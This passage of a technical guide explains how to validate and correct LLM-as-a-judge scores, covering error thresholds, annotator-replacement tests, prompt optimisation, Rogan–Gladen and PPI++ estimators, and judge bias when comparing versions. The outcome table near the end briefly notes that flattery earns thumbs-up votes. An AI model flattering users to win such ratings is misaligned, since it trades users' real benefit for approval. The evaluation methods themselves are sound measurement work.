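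### Deciding how good is good enough

The simplest bar is a fixed number. The SkillsMP guide sets a target of more than 90% for both sensitivity and specificity, with 80% as the minimum. Drupal's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation for a testing tool called AI Eval, calls a judge trusted when both rates reach 0.90. A team that sets a fixed bar in advance can't lower it after seeing a disappointing result.

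The shop's judge reaches 0.90 on sensitivity but not on specificity. The interval for specificity, 0.70 to 0.87, lies entirely below 0.90, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Because the interval includes 80%, it is unclear whether the judge meets the 80% minimum. For the whole interval to lie above 80%, the judge would have to catch 72 of the 80 failures (90%), so aiming for 90% is a reasonable way to make sure of 80% with a test this size. If the test had only 20 failures, the judge would have to catch all 20 to meet the same standard.

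No fixed number takes account of what mistakes cost. Out of 1,000 live replies, 200 of them bad, the shop's two judges would make these mistakes:

| | Bad replies passed | Good replies failed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge (95% sensitivity, 60% specificity) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| New judge (90% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The new judge is better only if passing a bad reply does more harm than failing a good one. That is probably true if a bad reply gives away money and a false alarm takes a colleague two minutes to clear. But if the assistant improves until only 50 replies in 1,000 are bad, the new judge would catch 10 more bad replies and raise about 48 more false alarms, so it would be better only if passing a bad reply did nearly five times as much harm as a false alarm. J is higher for the new judge in both situations because it gives a point of sensitivity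 the same weight as a point of specificity, however much harm each kind of error does.

Chrome for Developers sets different targets for different criteria in its example, an app that writes company mottos and picks colours. It wants to catch every toxic motto and accepts some false alarms, but for brand fit it treats missed failures and false alarms as equally serious. Netflix gives specificity three times the weight of sensitivity when it tunes its judges for recommendation explanations. Kong and colleagues justify this weighting because members see a bad explanation if the judge passes it, whereas a good explanation that the judge fails is only rewritten or dropped.

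The right bar also depends on how the shop uses the judge. If the judge blocks individual replies, the shop should set the bar by how bad each mistake would be. If the shop only compares average scores between two versions of the assistant, a single wrong verdict doesn't affect any customer, so J is the better guide.

### Comparing the judge with human graders

Fixed bars also don't account for how hard the task is. If the shop's experts match each other on only 85% of replies, it makes little sense to demand 95% from the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this idea in a statistical test of whether the judge could replace a human grader, or annotator. The test needs at least three graders and a random sample of 50 to 100 items.

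1. Leave out one grader, say Expert A, and treat the others as the standard.
2. For each reply, work out what share of the remaining graders the judge matches and what share Expert A matches. Whichever has the higher share wins, and equal shares are a tie.
3. Calculate two "advantage probabilities": how often the judge does at least as well as Expert A, and how often Expert A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
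4. Test whether the judge's probability is higher than Expert A's minus an allowance called ε. The allowance reflects the extra cost of human grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat the process for every grader, applying the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for the extra false positives that come from running several tests.
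6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the graders.

The test in step 4 is a paired t-test. Each reply scores +1 if the expert wins, −1 if the judge wins and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s/√n), where d is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of replies. A strongly negative t means that the judge beats the expert.

With three experts and pass-or-fail grades, most replies end in ties. The judge loses to an expert only when all three experts agree and the judge contradicts them. It wins only when that expert is the odd one out and the judge sides with the other two. Suppose that over 100 replies the judge contradicts a unanimous panel seven times:

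| Expert left out | Judge wins | Expert wins | Ties | Judge's advantage probability | Expert's advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

When ε is 0.2, the judge easily beats all three experts. Against Expert C, for example, d is 0.04, s is about 0.315 and t is about −5.1. When ε is 0.1, the judge beats A and B but not C, which is still enough to pass. When ε is 0, it beats none of them.

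So the result depends heavily on ε, and 0.2 is a large allowance. At that setting, the judge would still beat all three experts if it contradicted a unanimous panel on 15 replies in 100 and won only five comparisons against each expert. Such a judge might be good value for labelling a research dataset, where expert time is the main expense. A shop that worries about improper refunds should choose a smaller allowance before running the test.

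Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Their results show why an accuracy threshold alone can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority grade only 38% of the time on a task with 16 possible answers, yet it passed because people often disagreed with each other too. On expert comparisons from MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. Results also varied within a single task. When grading images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A team with several criteria should therefore test each one separately.

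The test assumes that the graders' collective view is right. If all three experts misread the refund policy in the same way, the judge must make the same mistake to pass. Weak graders are easy to beat, so a careless or dishonest team could pass by hiring bad ones. Calderon and colleagues ask teams to report how well their graders agree and, where agreement is low, to use an ε below 0.1 and grade more items. For teams with a single trusted expert, they offer a version that compares how well the judge and non-experts match that expert, but this version is also too easy to pass if the non-experts are poor graders.

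Many companies can't have the same three people grade everything. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three inventors of the earlier test, removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human grades for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's grade, and checks whether the grades then agree less. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. In simulations where the right answers were known, the test with 200 items approved 98% of judges that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it approved 88% of the better ones. The test needs more items for pass-or-fail grades than for grades with several categories.

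Omar and colleagues then tried 18 recent models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On one dataset of images with known correct labels, nine set-ups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate set-ups did. A model that guesses at random can pass when people barely agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2.

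### Using disagreements to improve the judge

A judge that misses the bar goes back to the development replies. There, suppose the shop's judge wrongly passes 14 replies and wrongly fails 10. Someone needs to read all 24, because they have different causes:

- Nine of the wrong passes depend on a purchase date or another fact in the order record, which the judge never received. No change of wording will fix these, so the shop has to add the record to the judge's input.
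- Three come from a vague sentence in the refund policy, which the experts rewrite.
- In the other two, the expert made the mistake, so the shop corrects the grade.
- Eight of the ten wrong fails are correct but curt replies. The shop tells the judge to ignore tone.
- The last two have no obvious cause.

This is why Husain and Shankar advise reading some disagreements before letting software rewrite the prompt. An optimiser that only changes wording might make the judge fail every refund that lacks a visible date, which would hide the fact that information is missing and cause good replies to fail. Husain and Shankar also recommend a separate judge for each kind of failure, because a judge that looks for many faults at once is harder to align with people. If both rates are low, the SkillsMP guide suggests trying a more capable model.

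hamel.dev describes how Husain measured agreement with a spreadsheet in the Honeycomb project. He sent the company's expert, Phillip Carter, each query with the judge's critique and verdict, and Carter added his own. Husain revised the prompt to reduce disagreements, and agreement passed 90% after three rounds. Reading the critiques also helped Carter notice that he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. But because he could see the judge's reasoning while he graded, some of the improvement may have come from his grades shifting towards the judge's.

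A judge's faults are easier to sort when graders write down their reasons. At Dropbox, graders reviewing a chat assistant added notes and failure codes, such as "stale evidence" or "missing context", to their scores. Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) explain in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* that these notes and codes let the team correct one fault in a judge, such as giving high scores to answers based on outdated information, without changing the rest of its criteria. They report improvements in the chat assistant but do not report how well the judges agreed with people before and after the corrections.

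Nubank automated the revision with GEPA, a program in which one language model studies a prompt's mistakes and proposes better instructions. The judge ran on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a larger one, GPT-5.1, proposed the changes, using the analysts' written explanations. Gupta and colleagues report the accuracy on the test part:

| What the judge checks | Test examples (approx.) | Always guessing the commoner grade | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
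|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 266 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 27 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking of card delivery data | 245 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness of the response | 74 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The hand-written prompt for verifying customer input did worse than guessing. The judge was supposed to check that the assistant collected a full delivery address before sending a replacement card. With this 12-line prompt, it marked conversations as failures when nobody needed a new card or when the customer had already confirmed the address on file. The optimised prompt is about 80 lines long and has the judge check for those two cases first.

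The improvement makes sense, but the optimised judge's accuracy of 88.9% is hard to interpret because the test had only about 27 examples. Depending on where its three mistakes fell, the judge could have recognised all six examples with the rarer grade or only three of them. The gain of 15 points in checking delivery data is much stronger evidence that optimisation can help, because it was measured on about 245 examples.

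Gupta and colleagues see the poor score as a warning about writing prompts by hand. But they compared GEPA with a brief first draft, and a person who had read the same disagreements might have fixed the same faults. GEPA did little for the small, freely downloadable models that Omar and colleagues tested. Those models passed the replacement test in 18.8% of cases with GEPA and 19.8% with the step-by-step prompt. Both findings can be right, because a better prompt may make a small model more accurate without making it as good as a human grader.

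### Why agreement between judge models is not accuracy

Gupta and colleagues also measured how well seven OpenAI models agreed with each other when given the same prompt for detecting failures to reissue a card. With the hand-written prompt, most pairs had a kappa near zero. With the optimised prompt, kappa reached 0.75 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.95 between the reasoning models GPT-5 and o3.

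This shows that the new prompt leaves less room for interpretation, but not that the models are right. GPT-4.1-mini still got 18% of the test examples wrong with the optimised prompt, and Gupta and colleagues do not report the other models' accuracy. If the shop ran its judge on seven models without giving any of them the order record, all seven might agree to pass the blender refund and all be wrong.

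The low starting point is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues attribute one kappa of zero to GPT-4.1-mini giving every example the same grade. Yet they report that the same model, with the hand-written prompt, was 77.8% accurate on the same task, where giving every example the same grade could be only about 51% accurate. Either the two results come from different conditions or one of them is a mistake.

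When two good models disagree about a reply, at least one is wrong or the criteria are unclear, so an expert should probably look at it. The shop still needs the human grade even if the models agree.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Sensitivity, specificity, kappa and J measure only the judge's verdicts, not its reasons. Netflix needs its judges' reasons to be right too, because when a judge rejects a recommendation explanation, the system passes the reason to the model that wrote the explanation as an instruction for the next draft. If the judge correctly rejected an explanation but gave the wrong reason, the model would try to fix a problem the explanation didn't have.

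Kong and colleagues therefore measure a reasoning-agreement rate, which is the share of human-failed examples that the judge also fails for the same reason. In the shop's test, the judge fails 64 of the 80 bad replies. If its reason matches the expert's in 52 of those, the rate is 52/80, or 65%. Missed failures also lower the rate, so it cannot exceed specificity.

Netflix uses this rate to tune a separate judge for each of the three criteria that every explanation must meet. The process starts from the guidelines written for human raters:

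1. The judge grades the examples, giving a verdict and a reason for each.
2. For examples that both the judge and the person failed, a second model, the meta-judge, checks whether their reasons match.
3. A third model receives the wrong verdicts, along with the correct rejections that had the wrong reason, and rewrites the criteria.
4. The cycle repeats until the judge reaches a set standard or runs out of attempts. Netflix keeps the version with the best score on a separate validation part, where the score is three times specificity plus sensitivity plus the reasoning-agreement rate.

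To test whether the reasons helped, Kong and colleagues ran the same process with only the wrong verdicts as feedback. They repeated the comparison eight times for each criterion, reshuffling the examples into new training, validation and test sets each time. On one criterion, tuning with reasons raised specificity more than tuning with verdicts alone, but it lowered sensitivity. On another, the original judge was close to perfect and neither method made much difference. On the remaining criterion, every revision based on verdicts alone made the judge much worse at catching failures, so the process returned to roughly the original criteria. Tuning with reasons improved all three measures on that criterion.

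The gains in specificity are the most convincing because they rest on human grades. The gains in reasoning agreement were measured less independently, since the same meta-judge gave feedback during tuning and scored the final results. Netflix did check the meta-judge against trained raters on 300 pairs of reasons, and its raw agreement with them was 98.6%. But Kong and colleagues do not report how many of the pairs had matching reasons. If 95% of them did, a meta-judge that always answered "match" would have agreed with the raters 95% of the time.

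The eight runs also reshuffled a single benchmark, so although the result does not depend on one lucky split, it may not hold for another product. Kong and colleagues also did not compare their method with GEPA, which can learn from written explanations too, as it did at Nubank. For the shop, the easiest way to benefit from the idea is to have an expert read the judge's reasons for the 64 replies it correctly failed and count how many it got right by accident.

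## Correcting the judge's scores for its known errors

The shop now runs its new judge on 5,000 randomly chosen live replies, and the judge passes 76% of them. The judge fails some good replies and passes some bad ones, so the shop can't take 76% as the share of good replies. But the shop knows from the golden set how often the judge makes each mistake, so it can use the 76% to estimate the share that its experts would pass.

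### Why the raw pass rate is biased

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the judge passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If π is the share of replies that the experts would pass, the share q that the judge passes is, on average,

q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

For this judge, q = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π), which gives these pass rates:

| Share the experts would pass | Judge's pass rate | Error |
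|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| 67% | 67% | none |
| 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| 95% | 86.5% | −8.5 points |

The judge overstates the pass rate of a poor assistant and understates that of a good one. Its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel when the true pass rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), a formula given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). For this judge, that rate is two-thirds.

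The bias also depends on the judge. The shop's first judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, would pass 84% of the same live replies. If the shop switched judges, its dashboard would show quality falling by eight percentage points even though the assistant hadn't changed.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the formula for π gives

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

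The denominator is Youden's J. For the shop, π = (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.56 / 0.70, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The formula can return impossible rates. If the judge passed 93% of replies, the corrected rate would be 104%. Analysts usually cap such a result at 100%, but the shop should first look for the cause. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 should pass at most about 90% of replies, so either the sensitivity estimated from the golden set is too low or the judge is more lenient on live replies than on the golden set.

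The corrected 80% is also only the share the experts would pass. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the human grades distort the judge's estimated error rates, and that a team can correct for these mistakes if it knows how often the graders err. This second correction assumes that the graders' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's among replies of the same true quality. The assumption would fail if neither the graders nor the judge saw the order record, because both would pass the blender refund.

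### How precise the corrected rate is

The estimate depends on three numbers, each from a sample: the judge's pass rate, its sensitivity and its specificity. The delta method, a standard approximation, works out how far the estimate moves when each number moves a little, then adds up the resulting variances. With n live replies, m₁ graded passes and m₀ graded failures, the variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

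where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The three terms in the square brackets are very unequal for the shop:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 5,000 live replies | 0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000 | 0.000036 | 6.1% |
| Specificity, from 80 graded failures | 0.20² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 80 | 0.000080 | 13.4% |
| Sensitivity, from 120 graded passes | 0.80² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 120 | 0.000480 | 80.5% |

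Dividing the total by J², which is 0.49, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 6.8 points, or about 73% to 87%. A team that ignored the judge's errors would report 76% plus or minus 1.2 points, a much narrower interval that excludes the corrected estimate of 80%.

Nearly 94% of the uncertainty comes from the 200 graded replies. Running the judge on all 300,000 replies from the week would only narrow the margin from 6.8 points to 6.6, but grading another 200 replies in the same mix would narrow it to 5.0.

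The correction removes a bias of 4 points but introduces a standard error of 3.5 points, so the corrected figure isn't always closer to the truth. With only 40 graded replies, half of them failures, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the corrected figure would probably be further from the truth than the raw one. Its advantage would be an interval wide enough to reflect the shop's uncertainty.

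The delta method is unreliable with small samples. If the judge caught 20 out of 20 failures, the formula would treat its specificity as 100% with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two graded groups, which makes the shop's sensitivity 109/122 and its specificity 65/82. They also add about two of each to the live replies, recalculate the estimate and its variance, and shift the centre slightly. The shop's interval becomes 74% to 88%, close to the simple interval. For the test with 40 graded replies, the adjusted interval runs from 67% to 100%.

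In simulations with 1,000 ungraded and 200 graded examples, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the crossover point.

### Which replies to grade next

Because the two kinds of graded reply contribute unequally to the uncertainty, Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a grading budget between them:

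m₀ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √κ × m₁, where κ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)

They suggest first grading a small pilot, such as ten passes and ten failures, to get rough error rates for the rule. With 1/q − 1 at 0.316 and κ at 2, the shop should have about 45 graded failures for every 100 graded passes. Most live replies are good, so an error in estimated sensitivity affects four times as many replies as an error in estimated specificity.

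Suppose the shop can afford 200 more grades, making 400 in all. Under the rule, 277 of the 400 should be passes and 123 should be failures, so the new grades should include 157 passes and 43 failures. A random sample of 200 live replies would contain about 160 passes and 40 failures, which is close enough that the shop can grade a random sample.

Using the rule instead of repeating the old mix narrows the margin only slightly, from 5.0 points to 4.8. The rule is more useful as a reminder that the best golden set depends on its purpose. A set with many failures is better for checking whether the judge catches bad replies, but a set of mostly passes is better for estimating the pass rate of an assistant that is usually right.

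If the experts graded 200 random live replies and passed 80%, the shop could report 80% plus or minus 5.5 points without using a judge. That interval is narrower than the one from the judge and the golden set together. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats a simple human count based on the same number of grades. When 80% of replies are good, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, if equal, must both be at least about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough to beat the human count at any true pass rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge improves the estimate depends on the task as well as the model.

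### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen does worse than a simple count of the human grades because it uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses the share of graded replies that the experts passed, which is itself an estimate of the live pass rate when those replies are a random sample.

Suppose the experts grade 200 random live replies and pass 158 of them, or 79%. The judge passes 150 of the same replies, or 75%, so it is 4 points too strict overall. It passes 76% of the 5,000 ungraded replies, and adding 4 points gives a corrected pass rate of 80%.

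PPI trusts the judge fully, which is a mistake if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added a weight, λ, in *PPI++* (2023):

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on ungraded replies − judge's pass rate on graded replies)

With λ at 0, the estimate is the human count alone, and with λ at 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best value for pass-or-fail grades, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

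λ = n/(n + m) × π(1 − π)J / [q(1 − q)]

where m is the number of graded replies. For the shop, λ is about 0.59, so the estimate is 79% + 0.59 × (76% − 75%) = 79.6%. The judge passed slightly fewer of the graded replies than of the others, which suggests that the experts happened to get a slightly worse batch, and the formula makes a partial allowance for it.

The table compares the methods when the shop has 200 randomly chosen graded replies and 5,000 ungraded ones, and 80% of replies are good. The weaker judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60%.

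| Method | Margin with the shop's judge (J = 0.70) | Margin with a weak judge (J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.6 points | ±35 points |
| PPI | ±4.9 points | ±8.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points | ±5.5 points |

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so it becomes almost useless with the weak judge. PPI++ instead lowers λ as J falls, until it relies almost entirely on the human grades. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI.

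They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the votes as graded examples, which gave 41 to 49 graded votes per contest. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Counting only the graded human votes would give an interval at most about 26 points wide, so with judges this weak, the shop would do as well using the human votes alone.

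Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a formula for checking in advance whether a judge is worth using. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades, and N is the total number of replies, then m graded replies are worth

m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

human grades. For the shop's judge, ρ² is 0.43, so its 200 grades are worth about 341. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human grades for each version of a system being compared, and his software refuses to apply the correction with fewer than 15.

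### When the golden set differs from live traffic

The comparison so far favours PPI++, but it assumes that the experts graded a random sample of live replies. The shop's original test set contained extra failures, so it did not meet this assumption. The experts passed 60% of its 200 replies and the judge passed 62%, so the judge looked 2 points too lenient. PPI would subtract those 2 points from the judge's 76% pass rate on live replies and report 74%. Rogan–Gladen gives 80% from the same grades.

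PPI goes wrong because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the golden set as on live traffic. That error depends on the share of good replies. The judge passes too many replies when 60% are good and too few when 80% are. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. If that holds, the sets can contain different mixes of passes and failures. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the live pass rate at 50% and varied the golden set's from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range, while PPI did not.

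*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/J turns the PPI++ formula into Rogan–Gladen. For the shop's test set, this gives 60% + (76% − 62%) / 0.70 = 80%. So the wide Rogan–Gladen interval results from using a golden set with a different mix.

The condition is easy to break. Suppose the shop filled its golden set with unusually subtle failures, and the judge catches 80% of those but 90% of ordinary ones. The judge would then pass 74% of live replies, and Rogan–Gladen would estimate the true pass rate at 77% instead of the correct 80%. A random sample of live replies is therefore the safest basis for either method, and a team that has one should normally use PPI++.

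### Why comparing two versions is harder

Teams often want to know whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, estimating the improvement is simpler than estimating either pass rate. J is the fraction of a real improvement that shows up in the judge's scores, so the shop only has to divide the judge effect (the difference between the two scores) by J.

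But the judge may make different mistakes on each version. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three known biases: judges may favour longer answers, answers from their own model family, or answers in a particular position when comparing two. The shop has found that its judge wrongly fails some correct replies for being curt. If a new prompt makes the assistant briefer, the judge will probably fail more of its correct replies.

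To see the effect, let the subscript 0 stand for the old version and 1 for the new one. Suppose sensitivity changes by ΔSe and specificity by ΔSp on the new version. The two pass rates are

q₀ = Se₀ × π₀ + (1 − Sp₀) × (1 − π₀)

q₁ = (Se₀ + ΔSe) × π₁ + (1 − Sp₀ − ΔSp) × (1 − π₁)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

judge effect = J₀ × (π₁ − π₀) + ΔSe × π₁ − ΔSp × (1 − π₁)

The first term is the true difference, shrunk by J. The other two have nothing to do with whether the new version is better.

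Schultzberg gives an example with a better judge than the shop's, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. The new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the judge is three points less sensitive to replies in the new style. The true gain adds 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points to the measured score, and the lost sensitivity subtracts 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The team therefore measures a loss of 0.25 points, even though the new version is 2 points better. In this example, any drop in sensitivity of more than about 2.6 points would make the new version score lower than the old one.

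If the team knew only that each error rate differed by at most three points between versions, the observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. That range would hardly help the team decide which version was better.

A judge's scores can agree well with people's overall and still differ between groups when people's scores don't. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged their scores. On a sample of the essays, this average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. The models' scores differed significantly by topic (p = 0.00019), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another slightly too low.

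After a PPI correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the apparent difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random selections of essays for human scoring, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, about what chance would produce. In his simulations of pass-or-fail grades, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce false findings about 37% of the time when it was strongly biased towards one version.

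### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler's May 2026 case study shows how large the problem can become with real models. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as graded examples and the rest for the comparison.

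In mathematics, the judges did moderately well on both models. In biology, they were far worse on Gemma 3:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Fiedler then estimated Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in several ways. The figures below are in percentage points.

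| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge scores | Rogan–Gladen, graded Qwen answers only | Rogan–Gladen, graded answers from both | PPI++, graded answers from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

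Gemma 3 was better at biology, but both judges' raw scores put it well behind. Correcting those scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers made the mistake worse. With Mistral Large as judge, the 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a team would have been confident that the wrong model was better.

The formula for unequal error explains most of this. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3's true advantage should have added about 1.8 points to the judge effect, and Mistral's lower sensitivity to its correct answers should have subtracted about 18.5. Dividing the observed −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 then enlarged the error, giving about −33. Gemma 4 also rejected many more of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's, so favouritism towards its own family can't explain its result.

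Some of these errors may not reflect bad judgement. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but Fiedler scored them on whether the model chose the right answer. A judge that rejected a correct guess because the reasoning was thin would therefore be marked wrong. The low J values show that the judges' verdicts were a poor measure of how accurate the answers were, but they don't prove that the judges were poor at biology.

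Using graded answers from both models removed the confident wrong answer, but other problems remained. In biology with Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by about nine points, and its intervals excluded the true difference. The overestimate was almost the same with both judges, so it probably came from the graded third of the questions, on which Gemma 3 may have done unusually well. When J is low, PPI++ depends mainly on those grades, so an unrepresentative sample directly skews the result.

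Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. He warns that the error rates may still differ even if the interval for the difference includes zero. In mathematics, that interval included zero for both judges, yet the correction based on Qwen's answers still gave a negative result with high confidence.

The difference in J can also miss a serious problem. Suppose the shop's judge is stricter on the new version, so that sensitivity falls by three points and specificity rises by three. J stays the same, but the judge effect is three points too low. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −9.9 to −2.1 points, which points to a drop that the difference in J did not show.

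### What each version needs

The shop needs human grades for replies from both versions, because a golden set built only from the old version's replies can't show how the judge scores the new style. The simplest plan is to have experts grade a random sample of each version's replies without knowing which version wrote them, and then apply PPI++ to each version separately. If the shop runs both versions on the same stored requests, the experts should grade both replies to each sampled request, so that differences in request difficulty cancel out.

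Checking a few grades is not enough to justify assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both versions. With 120 good replies from each version, the estimated difference in the judge's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 7.6 points. A test of that size could not reliably detect the three-point drop that reversed Schultzberg's result.

If the shop wrongly assumed that the judge's error rates were the same on both versions, adding more ungraded replies would make matters worse, because it would shrink the random error but not the bias. Suppose the new version raises the share of good replies from 80% to 82%, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on it. If the shop ran the judge on 300,000 replies from each version and divided the difference in the judge's pass rates by the old J of 0.70, it would report a loss of 1.5 points, plus or minus 0.4.

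If the shop corrects each version separately, extra ungraded replies are harmless but add little precision. With 200 graded and 5,000 ungraded replies per version, the margin on the difference is 6.0 points, and it would still be 5.9 with unlimited ungraded replies. To bring it down to 2 points, the experts would need to grade about 1,750 replies from each version, which is nearly 120 hours of work at two minutes a reply. Pairing, where the experts grade both versions' replies to the same requests, could cut that by almost half. If their grades for the two versions differed on only 10% of requests, about 960 requests would give the same precision, even without the judge.

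## Setting up a comparison with live users

The shop can use the judge's corrected scores to learn how many replies its experts would pass, but not whether customers are better off. To find that out, it has to choose a customer outcome to measure, then set up a comparison in which any difference comes from the assistant and not from the customers or their requests.

### Choosing the user outcome

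A good user outcome reflects real benefit, arrives soon, covers most users and is hard to distort. Each of the common choices falls short somewhere:

| Outcome | Link to real benefit | When it arrives | Who supplies it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Weak | Seconds | Most users who see a link | A reply that leaves out the answer also gets clicks |
| Thumbs up or down | Moderate, for one reply | Seconds | Very few users | Flattery earns votes and correct refusals lose them |
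| Satisfaction survey | Good for how the customer felt | Minutes to days | A minority | The people who answer may be unusual |
| Hand-off to a person | Partial | During the conversation | Everyone | Some requests need a person |
| Renewed contact | Good for support | Days | Everyone | Customers who give up also stay silent |
| Retention | Strong for the business, loose for any one reply | Weeks or months | Everyone | Prices and deliveries matter more |

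The length of a conversation, like a click, is ambiguous. *BoRP* (2026), which proposes a way to measure satisfaction with chatbots, points out that a long session can mean the user is absorbed or confused.

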